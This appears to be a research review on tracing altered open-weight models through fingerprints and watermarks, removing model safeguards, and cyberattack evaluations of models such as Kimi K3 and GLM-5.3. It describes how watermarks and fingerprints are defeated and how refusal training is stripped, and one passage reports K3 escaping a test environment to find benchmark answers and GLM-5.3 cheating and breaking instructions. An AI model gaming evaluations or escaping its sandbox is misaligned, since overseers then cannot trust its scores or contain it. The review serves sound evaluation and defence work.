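When *α* is 0.05, the set should contain every true ancestor at least 95 percent of the time. Qiu and colleagues used 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, related mostly by fine-tuning and quantization. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

The guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes large, and Qiu and colleagues used 100,000. It also doesn't cover ancestors missing from the candidate list, or prevent the set from including a model that is close for another reason, such as similar training data. But testing the candidates together avoids the growing risk of a false match that comes with testing more of them one at a time. If each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, a suspect with no parent on a list of 50 has about a 40 percent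 chance of matching at least one. Qiu and colleagues found that REEF and other methods named false parents more often as the list grew.

### Fingerprints put in before release

The fingerprints described so far are all natural, meaning that they arise from ordinary training without anyone planning for them. An outside researcher can therefore look for them in models that are already public, without the developer's help. But *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who can query a model can also extract its natural fingerprint and claim the model as their own.

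A developer can instead implant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Unlike a watermark in generated text, the fingerprint doesn't mark everything the model writes. The developer has to implant it before releasing the weights, and ordinary alterations can damage it. In Xu and Sheng's comparison on 48 derivatives, two implanted fingerprints survived in 52 and 58 percent of cases, while three methods that use the weights identified every model.

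Recognising a model by querying it is much less reliable when the person running the model deliberately conceals its origin. Nasery and colleagues defeated eight of ten recognition schemes completely, and the other two in 94 and 65 percent of queries.

Two newer methods are meant to withstand such efforts. In one, by Xiong and colleagues, a trusted authority keeps a secret key that turns ordinary text into a coded form, and the developer trains the model to decode it. A judge can later send coded text to a suspected service and check whether the answers resemble the original text. Xiong and colleagues report that this worked every time on 12 models, against more than ten kinds of attack.

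In *SEAL*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) hide a number in facts that the model already knows. To store each bit, they take a fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and adjust the model's internal representation of its subject towards one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1. On six models they had altered in various ways, they read back the bits with an average error of 0.95 percent from the weights and 1.21 percent from queries. The queries work only if the service running the model reveals the model's scores for possible next tokens.

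Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches, because a random 64-bit number would match only once in 2⁶⁴ tries. But with their error rate of 0.95 percent, all 64 bits would be correct only about 54 percent of the time if errors were independent. Allowing up to six wrong bits would recognise nearly all the altered models and still accept a random number only about once in 220 billion tries.

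No outside researchers appear to have published a test of either method. The ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues defeated had also performed well in their designers' tests, so the new results are best treated as provisional.

### Searching a million models

A test that works well on a few hundred pairs can still fail as a search tool. Suppose a developer looks for derivatives of its model among a million others, and 100 of them really are derivatives. The test detects 95 percent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 95 true derivatives and about 1,000 unrelated models. The chance that a flagged model is a derivative is:

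*95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%*

The test correctly clears 99.9 percent of unrelated models, but these outnumber derivatives by about 10,000 to 1, so more than nine out of ten accusations based on it would be wrong. In a dispute over a single model, if other evidence already made derivation as likely as not, a positive result would raise the probability to 99.9 percent.

Most published tests are too small to show a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 percent. Bin Adil and Aamir tested 107 wrong pairings without a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8 percent, or 28,000 wrong flags in a million. The 1 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues use would produce 10,000. A permutation test with 99 permutations has the same problem, because one in every hundred unrelated models will reach the lowest possible p-value by chance. If its assumptions about training are correct, Zhu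 and colleagues' faster calculation could avoid this, since a threshold of one in a billion would produce almost no false alarms among a million models.

A second test can remove most of the errors. If a different method with the same error rates checked the 1,095 flagged models, and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, about 90 true derivatives and one unrelated model would remain. Shared training data might fool both tests if both rely on queries, so it would be better to follow a query test with a comparison of weights where possible.

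The acceptable number of errors also depends on what happens to a flagged model. A repository could reasonably ask 1,095 uploaders to check the parent model they had declared, but deleting all 1,095 models would be hard to defend. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative, so modelDNA reports scores between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the only basis for enforcement.

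### Derivatives that remain hard to trace

Distillation is the biggest gap for methods that use weights. When the new model starts from random weights, Zhu and colleagues' test classifies it as independent of the model that taught it, and modelDNA cannot detect the connection either. Some studies list distilled models among the derivatives they recognise, but this can be misleading. Comparing weights can trace DeepSeek's distilled R1 models to Qwen or Llama, but not to R1.

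A distilled model's behaviour could in principle reveal its teacher. In Wu and colleagues' search, the closest match to one distilled R1 model was another distilled R1 model with a different base, perhaps because they had the same teacher. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes an implanted fingerprint that affects how a model organises its answers on a chosen subject, and examines whether models distilled from those answers inherit it. Such a fingerprint could help only developers who had implanted it in advance. Dai and colleagues' distillation test does not show whether a new model would inherit a mark, because they trained the marked model itself on another model's outputs.

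A merged model's parents are easier to identify when all the likely candidates are public. If one parent is unpublished, or a repository has since deleted it, part of the ancestry remains unexplained. Keeping fingerprints of deleted models would help. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, so a million would need only 1.5 TB.

Investigators can compare an altered model with the original only if they can download or query it. If a criminal runs the altered model on a private computer, investigators may have only a phishing email or an image that it produced, unless they seize the computer.

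## Experiments on tracing text and images to a model

An investigator who has only a model's output, such as a phishing email, a recording of a cloned voice or a malicious program, has to establish three links to identify the culprit from it:

1. **Output to family.** The text came from some version of Kimi K3, for example, and not from a human or another company's model.
2. **Family to derivative.** It came from one particular altered version.
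3. **Derivative to person.** A particular user ran that version.

An investigator with an 80 percent chance of getting each of the three links right would have only a 51 percent chance of getting them all right. Most experiments concern the link from output to model family. One way to establish that link is to set the model up in advance to mark everything it writes.

### How a text watermark works

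In the best-known text watermark, KGW, software adjusts the model's scores before each token is chosen. It uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and raises the scores of the tokens on it. The list is different at almost every step. If it contains a quarter of the vocabulary and its tokens together have a 25 percent chance of coming next, a typical bonus of 2 points raises that chance to 71 percent.

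Readers don't notice the watermark because several words would usually work equally well. When only one token makes sense, as often happens in mathematics or computer code, the bonus has little effect and the watermark is weaker.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many tokens of a text are on them. If *T* is the number of tokens, *g* the number of green ones and *γ* the green share of the vocabulary, the test is:

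*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. In an unmarked text with *T* = 200 and *γ* = 0.25, about 50 tokens will be green, give or take 6. If 90 are green, *z* is about 6.5, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. If 58 are green, *z* is about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked text in ten would score that high, so the result is too weak to show that the text is marked.

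Short messages are hard to test. If 9 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same as in the 90-token example, but *z* is only 2.1, just below the 2.3 needed to keep false alarms at 1 percent.

### Building the watermark into the weights

Someone who runs a language model at home controls the program that chooses the tokens and can leave out the watermarking step. Image models have the same weakness. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports that disabling a single line of source code removed the watermark in the original open release of Stable Diffusion.

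Researchers therefore try to alter the weights so that the model produces marked text without extra software. One method is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a watermarked version of itself until it favours the green tokens unaided. Another, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights and keeps that noise as the secret key. The detector checks whether moving the weights in the direction of the noise would make the suspect text more probable. More noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) reduces this trade-off by training the model further, with the detector's score as a reward and a penalty for poor text.

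People routinely alter open-weight models, so the watermark also has to survive changes to the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They watermarked the model, altered it, had it write 100 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each, and counted how many the detector recognised. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5 percent of unwatermarked texts.

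| Alteration | Distilled KGW | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Training an adapter on mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Each test used only 100 texts, so small differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning are designed to preserve what a model does, so they also preserve the watermark. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behaviour, and even 500 training steps on web text cut detection to 35 percent for distilled KGW and 48 percent for GaussMark. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test abliteration, which changes the weights so little that a watermark might well survive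 it.

Training a watermark into a model with more text helps it survive later fine-tuning. In an experiment on a small GPT-2-type model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. Detection after fine-tuning on mathematics rose from 66 to 91 percent, but fine-tuning on web text still weakened the watermark considerably. Using this much training on a large model would be expensive.

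### Newer text watermarks

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, train a model so that its watermark survives merging. At every training step they temporarily merge the model with the unmarked original and adjust the weights so that the merged version carries the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation.

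Fine-tuning still weakened detection. Before fine-tuning, the detector recognised about 98 percent of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked ones. After someone fine-tuned the model on German or mathematics, detection fell to between 15 and 25 percent for texts of that kind and to between 28 and 40 percent for other texts. Merging two such models recovered some of the lost signal.

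*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The changed layer selects from a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to lead to the same lists. When another model paraphrased the marked text, the detector still recognised 91 percent of texts from Llama 2 7B and 79 percent from Mistral 7B, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

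OpenStamp also survived quantization. After fine-tuning on instructions, the detector still recognised every news text from the altered Llama model but only 70 percent of its answers to users' requests, which are closer to what a criminal would ask for. Bakshi and colleagues also tried to erase the mark by replacing the last layer and training a new one on 800 million tokens of text. This made the model useless, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15 for the marked model.

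The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original:

*LLR = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked / p_original)*

The developer must keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had both the original and the watermarked layer could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. This rules out OpenStamp for models whose unmarked weights are already public. Only the developer can run the test, so the police would have to ask the developer for help.

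Unlike *z*, this score has no known distribution for unmarked text, because typical values depend on who or what wrote the text. The developer has to choose a threshold from examples, and the false-alarm rate depends on which examples are used. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a different watermark, for models that use experts as K3 does, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In a test on a DeepSeek model, a threshold based only on that model's own unmarked text wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of human writing. A threshold that also took other kinds of text into account reduced this to 1.5 percent.

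Even a watermark that survived every alteration would cover only the models that carry it. A fraudster who wants to avoid being traced can use one of the many capable models already published without one. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person, rather than a model, wrote the text.

### Images, video and sound

Image models such as Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of the picture, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder for about a minute so that every image it produced contained a hidden 48-bit number. Their detector recognised 99 percent of unedited images at an estimated false-alarm rate of one in a billion. It recognised 84 percent of images cropped to a tenth of the picture, and 65 percent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

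Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the decoder again, but this damaged the images. A year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues removed it with a different fine-tuning method that preserved image quality (*Stable Signature is Unstable*, 2024).

A developer can put the mark in the decoder or in the part that generates the compressed picture. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. After various edits to one model's images, their software read 97 percent of the hidden bits correctly with the mark in the decoder and 95 percent with it in the generating part, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

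Ordinary users could remove a mark from either location without meaning to. A user can swap a marked decoder for an unmarked one. A mark in the generating part survives that swap, but training a LoRA adapter can erase it. People mostly share adapters on Civitai, which means many popular derivatives could lose the mark.

Rebuffi and colleagues left video for future work. A watermark added by a separate program has the same basic problem for cloned voices as for text and images.

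### Why a watermark in a public file cannot identify the user

Everyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI's repository gets the same file. If OpenAI had put a perfect watermark in it, a marked phishing email would show that somebody had used that model or a derivative, but not which downloader had done so, because every copy would produce the same mark. *ZK-Trace* (2026) likewise distinguishes proving who owns a model from identifying who received it, which requires a different identifier in each copy.

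Fernandez and colleagues tested such a system by giving each recipient's copy its own 48-bit signature. As with a long list of candidate parent models, the risk of a false match grows with the number of signatures. If it is *f* for one signature, then for *N* recipients it is:

*1 − (1 − f)ᴺ*

The detector therefore has to be stricter when there are more recipients. To keep the overall chance of a false match below one in a million, Fernandez and colleagues required 41 matching bits for one recipient and 44 for 1,000. They made 1,000 marked models and estimated the results for larger numbers by adding signatures that no model used. With 100,000 recipients, they could identify the right one from a single unedited image 98 percent of the time, and from an image with the combined edits 40 percent of the time. They never identified the wrong person. Having three edited images from the same user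 would raise the 40 percent to nearly 80 percent.

Two recipients can defeat this simple system by averaging the weights of their copies. The averaged model keeps the bits on which their signatures agree, and the rest come out random. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits, so the averaged model would match each recipient's signature on about 36, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 36 would not help much, because about three dozen innocent people among 100,000 recipients would match that well by chance. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several participants train together, also found that simple marks in each copy do not withstand this kind of collusion.

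Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, try to make averaging copies of a model useless. They rearrange, rescale and change the signs of some parameters differently in each copy, without changing the images it produces. Averaging two copies then mixes parameters that do not correspond. In one test, the FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) rose from 23 to 79. The method discourages collusion but does not identify the colluders.

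Distribution is the larger obstacle, because the publisher would have to check every recipient's identity, give each a different file and record who received which. It could send everyone the same main file and mark only a small component, but it could not allow mirrors or torrents of the complete model. If one recipient leaked a copy, images made by everyone who downloaded it would carry that recipient's signature. The signature could help identify who leaked the model, as Meta might have wanted when LLaMA appeared on 4chan, but it would not identify who made the images. A forger who obtained the detector could also add a recipient's signature to other images, so a match should not be the only evidence against anyone.

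### Attributing outputs without a watermark

Most text that investigators see has no watermark, but a model's habits of vocabulary and sentence structure can identify it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked five leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to name the company, model family and exact model behind a text. The texts included stories, articles and opinion pieces. The models had no list of candidates and could not use tools.

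The three models that were best at telling AI text from human writing attributed almost every Kimi K3 text to Claude. An investigator who relied on them would have contacted Anthropic, which had no record of the request, even though the text came from an open-weight model that anyone could run. The mistake would have been more convincing because all three agreed. Models from different companies increasingly write alike, which makes such errors more likely.

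*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that earlier studies often identified a text's source, but it is less clear how well this works when the candidate models are similar or when someone has shortened or paraphrased the text. Methods that work in one language do not always work in another. A police investigation would face all these difficulties at once, because the message would be short and perhaps translated, and the possible sources would include thousands of derivatives that may write almost identically.

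Detecting unmarked AI images also produced many errors when Fernandez and colleagues looked at the problem in 2023. The best method they knew of found half of the generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 percent of real ones. At that rate, a platform that received a billion real images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million of them. Identifying which model made an image is even harder, especially if the candidates are versions of the same model.

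### Finding the person first

Tse and colleagues note that developers cannot trace misuse of their open weights to its source, but the police can investigate a crime without identifying the model. A phishing email passes through mail servers and usually links to a website that somebody registered and paid to host. Stolen money has to go to an account, and malware often contacts a server that its operator controls. Records of these servers, websites and accounts can lead to a suspect whether a person or a model wrote the email or malware.

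If a criminal wrote a phishing email with a model on a commercial host that keeps logs, the host can search them for the email's exact words and find the account that requested it. This would be far stronger evidence than a similar style, though the account might be stolen or registered under a false name. A company that rents out processors might have only payment details and connection times, because the customer runs the model and doesn't have to share any text with the company.

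A criminal who runs the model at home leaves no such records with a host. But if the police trace that person through payments and seize the computer, they can compare the weights on it with those of known models, which is much more reliable than working from the text. They may also find saved prompts and drafts. The investigation then works in reverse, from the person to the derivative and then to its family.

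A fraud conviction will rarely depend on which model generated the email. The model's identity matters more to researchers studying whether a particular release has increased crime, but they can seldom seize computers to find out which model was used.

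## Tests of altered models on cyberattack tasks

If a publisher can't withdraw an altered model and the police can rarely trace it, the harm the model does depends largely on which tasks it will attempt and which it can complete. Testers measure this by giving models a fixed set of tasks on isolated computers, against targets set up only for the test. For cyberattacks, the tasks range from short security puzzles to break-ins on simulated company networks.

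### Willingness and ability

Willingness is the share of harmful requests that a model attempts instead of refusing. Ability is the share it completes when it does try. If willingness is *w*, ability is *a*, and the model is equally likely to refuse easy and hard requests, the share of requests that give an attacker a working result is:

*S = w × a*

Removing a model's safeguards raises *w* but can't push *S* above *a*, so it adds little to the danger of a model that is bad at hacking. It can also lower *a* by damaging the model. A complete test would measure *w* and *a* before and after the alteration, but testers usually make only some of these four measurements.

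### What safeguard removal changes

In July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot study that mostly tested whether models were willing to comply with harmful requests. The organisation sent requests about terrorism in general, not hacking specifically, to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models were community versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals.

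The pilot shows that anyone can download a model that almost never refuses. It covered only two models, too few to establish a typical compliance rate, and the 74 percent that 10a Labs cites for another group of altered models may be closer to typical. Removing safeguards can also degrade a model's performance, particularly at the largest sizes, so a model that answers every question may answer some of them badly.

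*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's September 2026 study of GLM-5.3, the original model refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic removed its safeguards, the model refused between 2 and 12 percent and did no worse on science questions. Removing them took about $4,400 of computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is very little tamper resistance for a model that needs data-centre hardware to run. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

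Suppose GLM-5.3 completes 12 percent of the exploit tasks it attempts, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests. If it attempts 10 percent of requests before the alteration and 93 percent after, *S* rises from 1.2 percent to about 11 percent. Even if the alteration cut the model's ability by a quarter, *S* would be about 8 percent. Removing the safeguards would have to damage the model's ability severely to cancel out the gain from attempting more requests.

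This calculation probably overstates the effect, because it uses the refusal rate for clearly harmful requests. Much security work looks the same whether the person asking is an attacker or an employee, so an unaltered model may attempt it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the study, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated trials, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

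Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list three layers in a Reuters report: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, so Z.ai could do this work and still release a file that Fasano and colleagues describe as lacking meaningful safeguards.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

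Safeguard removal makes even less difference if the original model already attempts cyberattack tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, jointly tested the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot was hosting, with its safeguards in place (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Those safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to develop exploits or attack networks, so the results are a reasonable guide to what an altered copy could do.

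One test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. To measure the US models' full ability, the testers had switched off their outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

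K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Its average of 17 steps is harder to interpret as a measure of damage, because an attacker who gets stuck at step 17 may gain nothing or may already have found something worth stealing.

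A low success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of seven is more likely than not to succeed. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But repetition doesn't help a model that gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

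Retrying would also be riskier against a real company. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. They gave K3 initial access and made sure there was a route to the end of the task. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it initial access. Plenty of small businesses have networks like that, but the test can't show how K3 would do against a bank.

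### GLM-5.3 and browser flaws

An exploit is a program or web page that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The stages range from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, the most serious outcome. All 41 flaws in the test are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

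K3 did not reach the last stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average. A month after that evaluation came out, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56.

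Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 56 successes. The two models could be equally good at this task, or Mythos Preview could be somewhat better. In another test, where the goal was to take full control of 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

The 12 percent figure does not show how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 could exploit. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, 50 successes could mean that the model exploited the same five flaws every time, or that it exploited all 41 at least once. An attacker with time to retry could exploit 12 percent of the flaws in the first case and all of them in the second.

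CAISI also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published very different results from Anthropic's. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Results are therefore comparable only when testers use the same scoring method.

| Model | Tester | What the figure counts | Result on ExploitBench |
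|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI | Progress through the stages | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Progress through the stages | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Flaws fully exploited | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% |
| Best US result | CAISI, September | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts |
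| Mythos Preview | Fasano and colleagues | Complete exploits | 56 of 410 attempts |

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in finding that a cheap open competitor is dangerous. CAISI, which sells no models, described GLM-5.3 as "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", though clearly weaker than the best US models. The two assessments are more consistent than they appear from the headline figures, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April and CAISI compared it with the best available in September.

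Anthropic also tried the models in open-ended sessions, which resemble real work more closely. One researcher left GLM-5.3 to examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Two sessions are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that these models sometimes need little supervision.

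### Scores that are too high or too low

A model can get a high score without having the skill a test is meant to measure. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. According to Pogorelec in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they count a success. Escaping from a test environment is itself a hacking skill, so this kind of cheating is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

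Low scores are less reassuring for open-weight models. The 0 of 41 result for K3 would be quite likely even if its true success rate on similar flaws were a few percent. AISI says its methods probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not adjust its set-up to maximise their performance. After a release, anyone can make such adjustments or fine-tune the model on security tasks. A score published in July is closer to a minimum for what people can do with the same file in December. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

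### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by release date. They find the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between the two releases. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months.

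AISI measured the lag in two ways. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 was level with models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer tests. Still, AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025.

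In the most recent estimate, published on 17 September 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure of cyber ability, according to Vonk. Anthropic's results suggest a similar lag, since Mythos Preview appeared in April and the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. The figure may already have changed, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro five weeks after CAISI's estimate. AISI, discussing the jumps it saw in April, warns that the lag could also grow if a closed developer makes another sudden advance.

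The lag between open models and the frontier can be a misleading guide to what attackers can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, and the public versions of other leading US models have safeguards that an attacker must get past. GLM-5.3 is available to anyone who can rent the hardware. An attacker without access to the restricted models may therefore find that an open model is the best one they can freely use for hacking, even if it is many months behind the frontier.

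The lag is more useful to defenders. If they can use the strongest closed models first, they have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar help from an open model. Anthropic tried to provide this head start with Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These still have to be repaired, and repairing 10,000 in four months would mean about 80 a day. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers.

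### Removing attack material from training

Safeguards are meant to make a capable model refuse to help with attacks. A developer can instead try to make the model less capable by leaving material about attacks out of its training data. This is harder for a user to reverse, because removing the model's refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Developers have also tried leaving out biological data.

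Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the company wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skills.

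Moonshot compared two versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3.

An attacker might not notice the difference. If failures were random, the released model would succeed on 96 percent of tasks within two attempts, more than the unfiltered version does in one. But the released model probably can't do some tasks however often it tries, and Moonshot's averages don't show how many. The removal would be more valuable if the 9.5-point drop came mostly from the hardest and most dangerous tasks.

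One likely reason for the small effect is that the removal came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it still had whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data. The other likely reason is that exploiting a flaw is largely programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about what will go wrong, write a test and try again when it fails. Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to do the same for ordinary software, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

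Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that raised the upper limit of what open models could do in cyberattacks. It reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have exceeded that limit, and the released version is below it. This is a sensible use of marginal risk for one release, but the limit rises whenever a less cautious developer publishes a stronger model. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss had the same weakness.

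### Whether attack can be separated from defence

Z.ai took the opposite approach to Moonshot. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but both were better at building exploits in Z.ai's tests. Z.ai argued that strong defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few closed companies.

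Defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, and attackers do the same work to exploit it. Building an exploit is more useful to attackers, but defenders also do it to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair urgently and to check that the repair works. Removing either skill from a model would therefore hurt honest users. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, and a model with less training on security will presumably do that less well.

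Attackers' and defenders' needs differ more in other tasks. Writing and testing a repair doesn't require skill in breaking into systems. Hiding from security software or moving unnoticed through somebody else's network is much more useful to a criminal, although companies do hire people to imitate such attacks. A developer might lose little by leaving out training on evasion while keeping training on finding and fixing flaws. This would remove less than leaving out cybersecurity material in general.

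Moonshot's published scores cover only exploitation, so they aren't enough to determine whether its filtering was selective. A better experiment would also measure how well the filtered and unfiltered models find and repair flaws in a company's own code. If the filtered model lost 9.5 points at attack and almost nothing at repair, the filtering was somewhat selective, but if it lost as much at both, Moonshot only released a slightly weaker model.

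Users can also add back abilities that a developer leaves out. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode reported, so anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model on security material, although this would take more skill and computing power than removing refusals. How much more is unknown, and the two scores Moonshot published don't show it. The amount matters because a few hundred dollars of training would hardly delay an attacker, but an attacker who needed Moonshot's practice environments and thousands of processors probably wouldn't bother. Researchers have studied the same question more closely for models with filtered biological training data, and for training methods meant to resist tampering.

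### Patching against a tool that stays available

UK AISI and CAISI published their results for K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own about five weeks after. By then Z.ai could no longer restrict who used the model, because the released weights could not be recalled.

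Developers can repair software flaws even though they can't withdraw released copies of a model. Installing a patch protects a computer from the exploit, whichever model the attacker used and whether or not anyone can trace that model. The permanent availability of GLM-5.3 is therefore less serious than it would be if the software it targets never changed. How much harm it does depends on how quickly developers write patches and people install them.

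Attackers can also learn from patches, because comparing the old code with the new can show where the flaw was. A flaw whose repair is already public is called an N-day, and the time before a user's computer receives the repair is called the patch gap. In open-source projects such as the browser Firefox, the repair appears in the public code before the developer ships the update, so for part of this gap users have no update to install.

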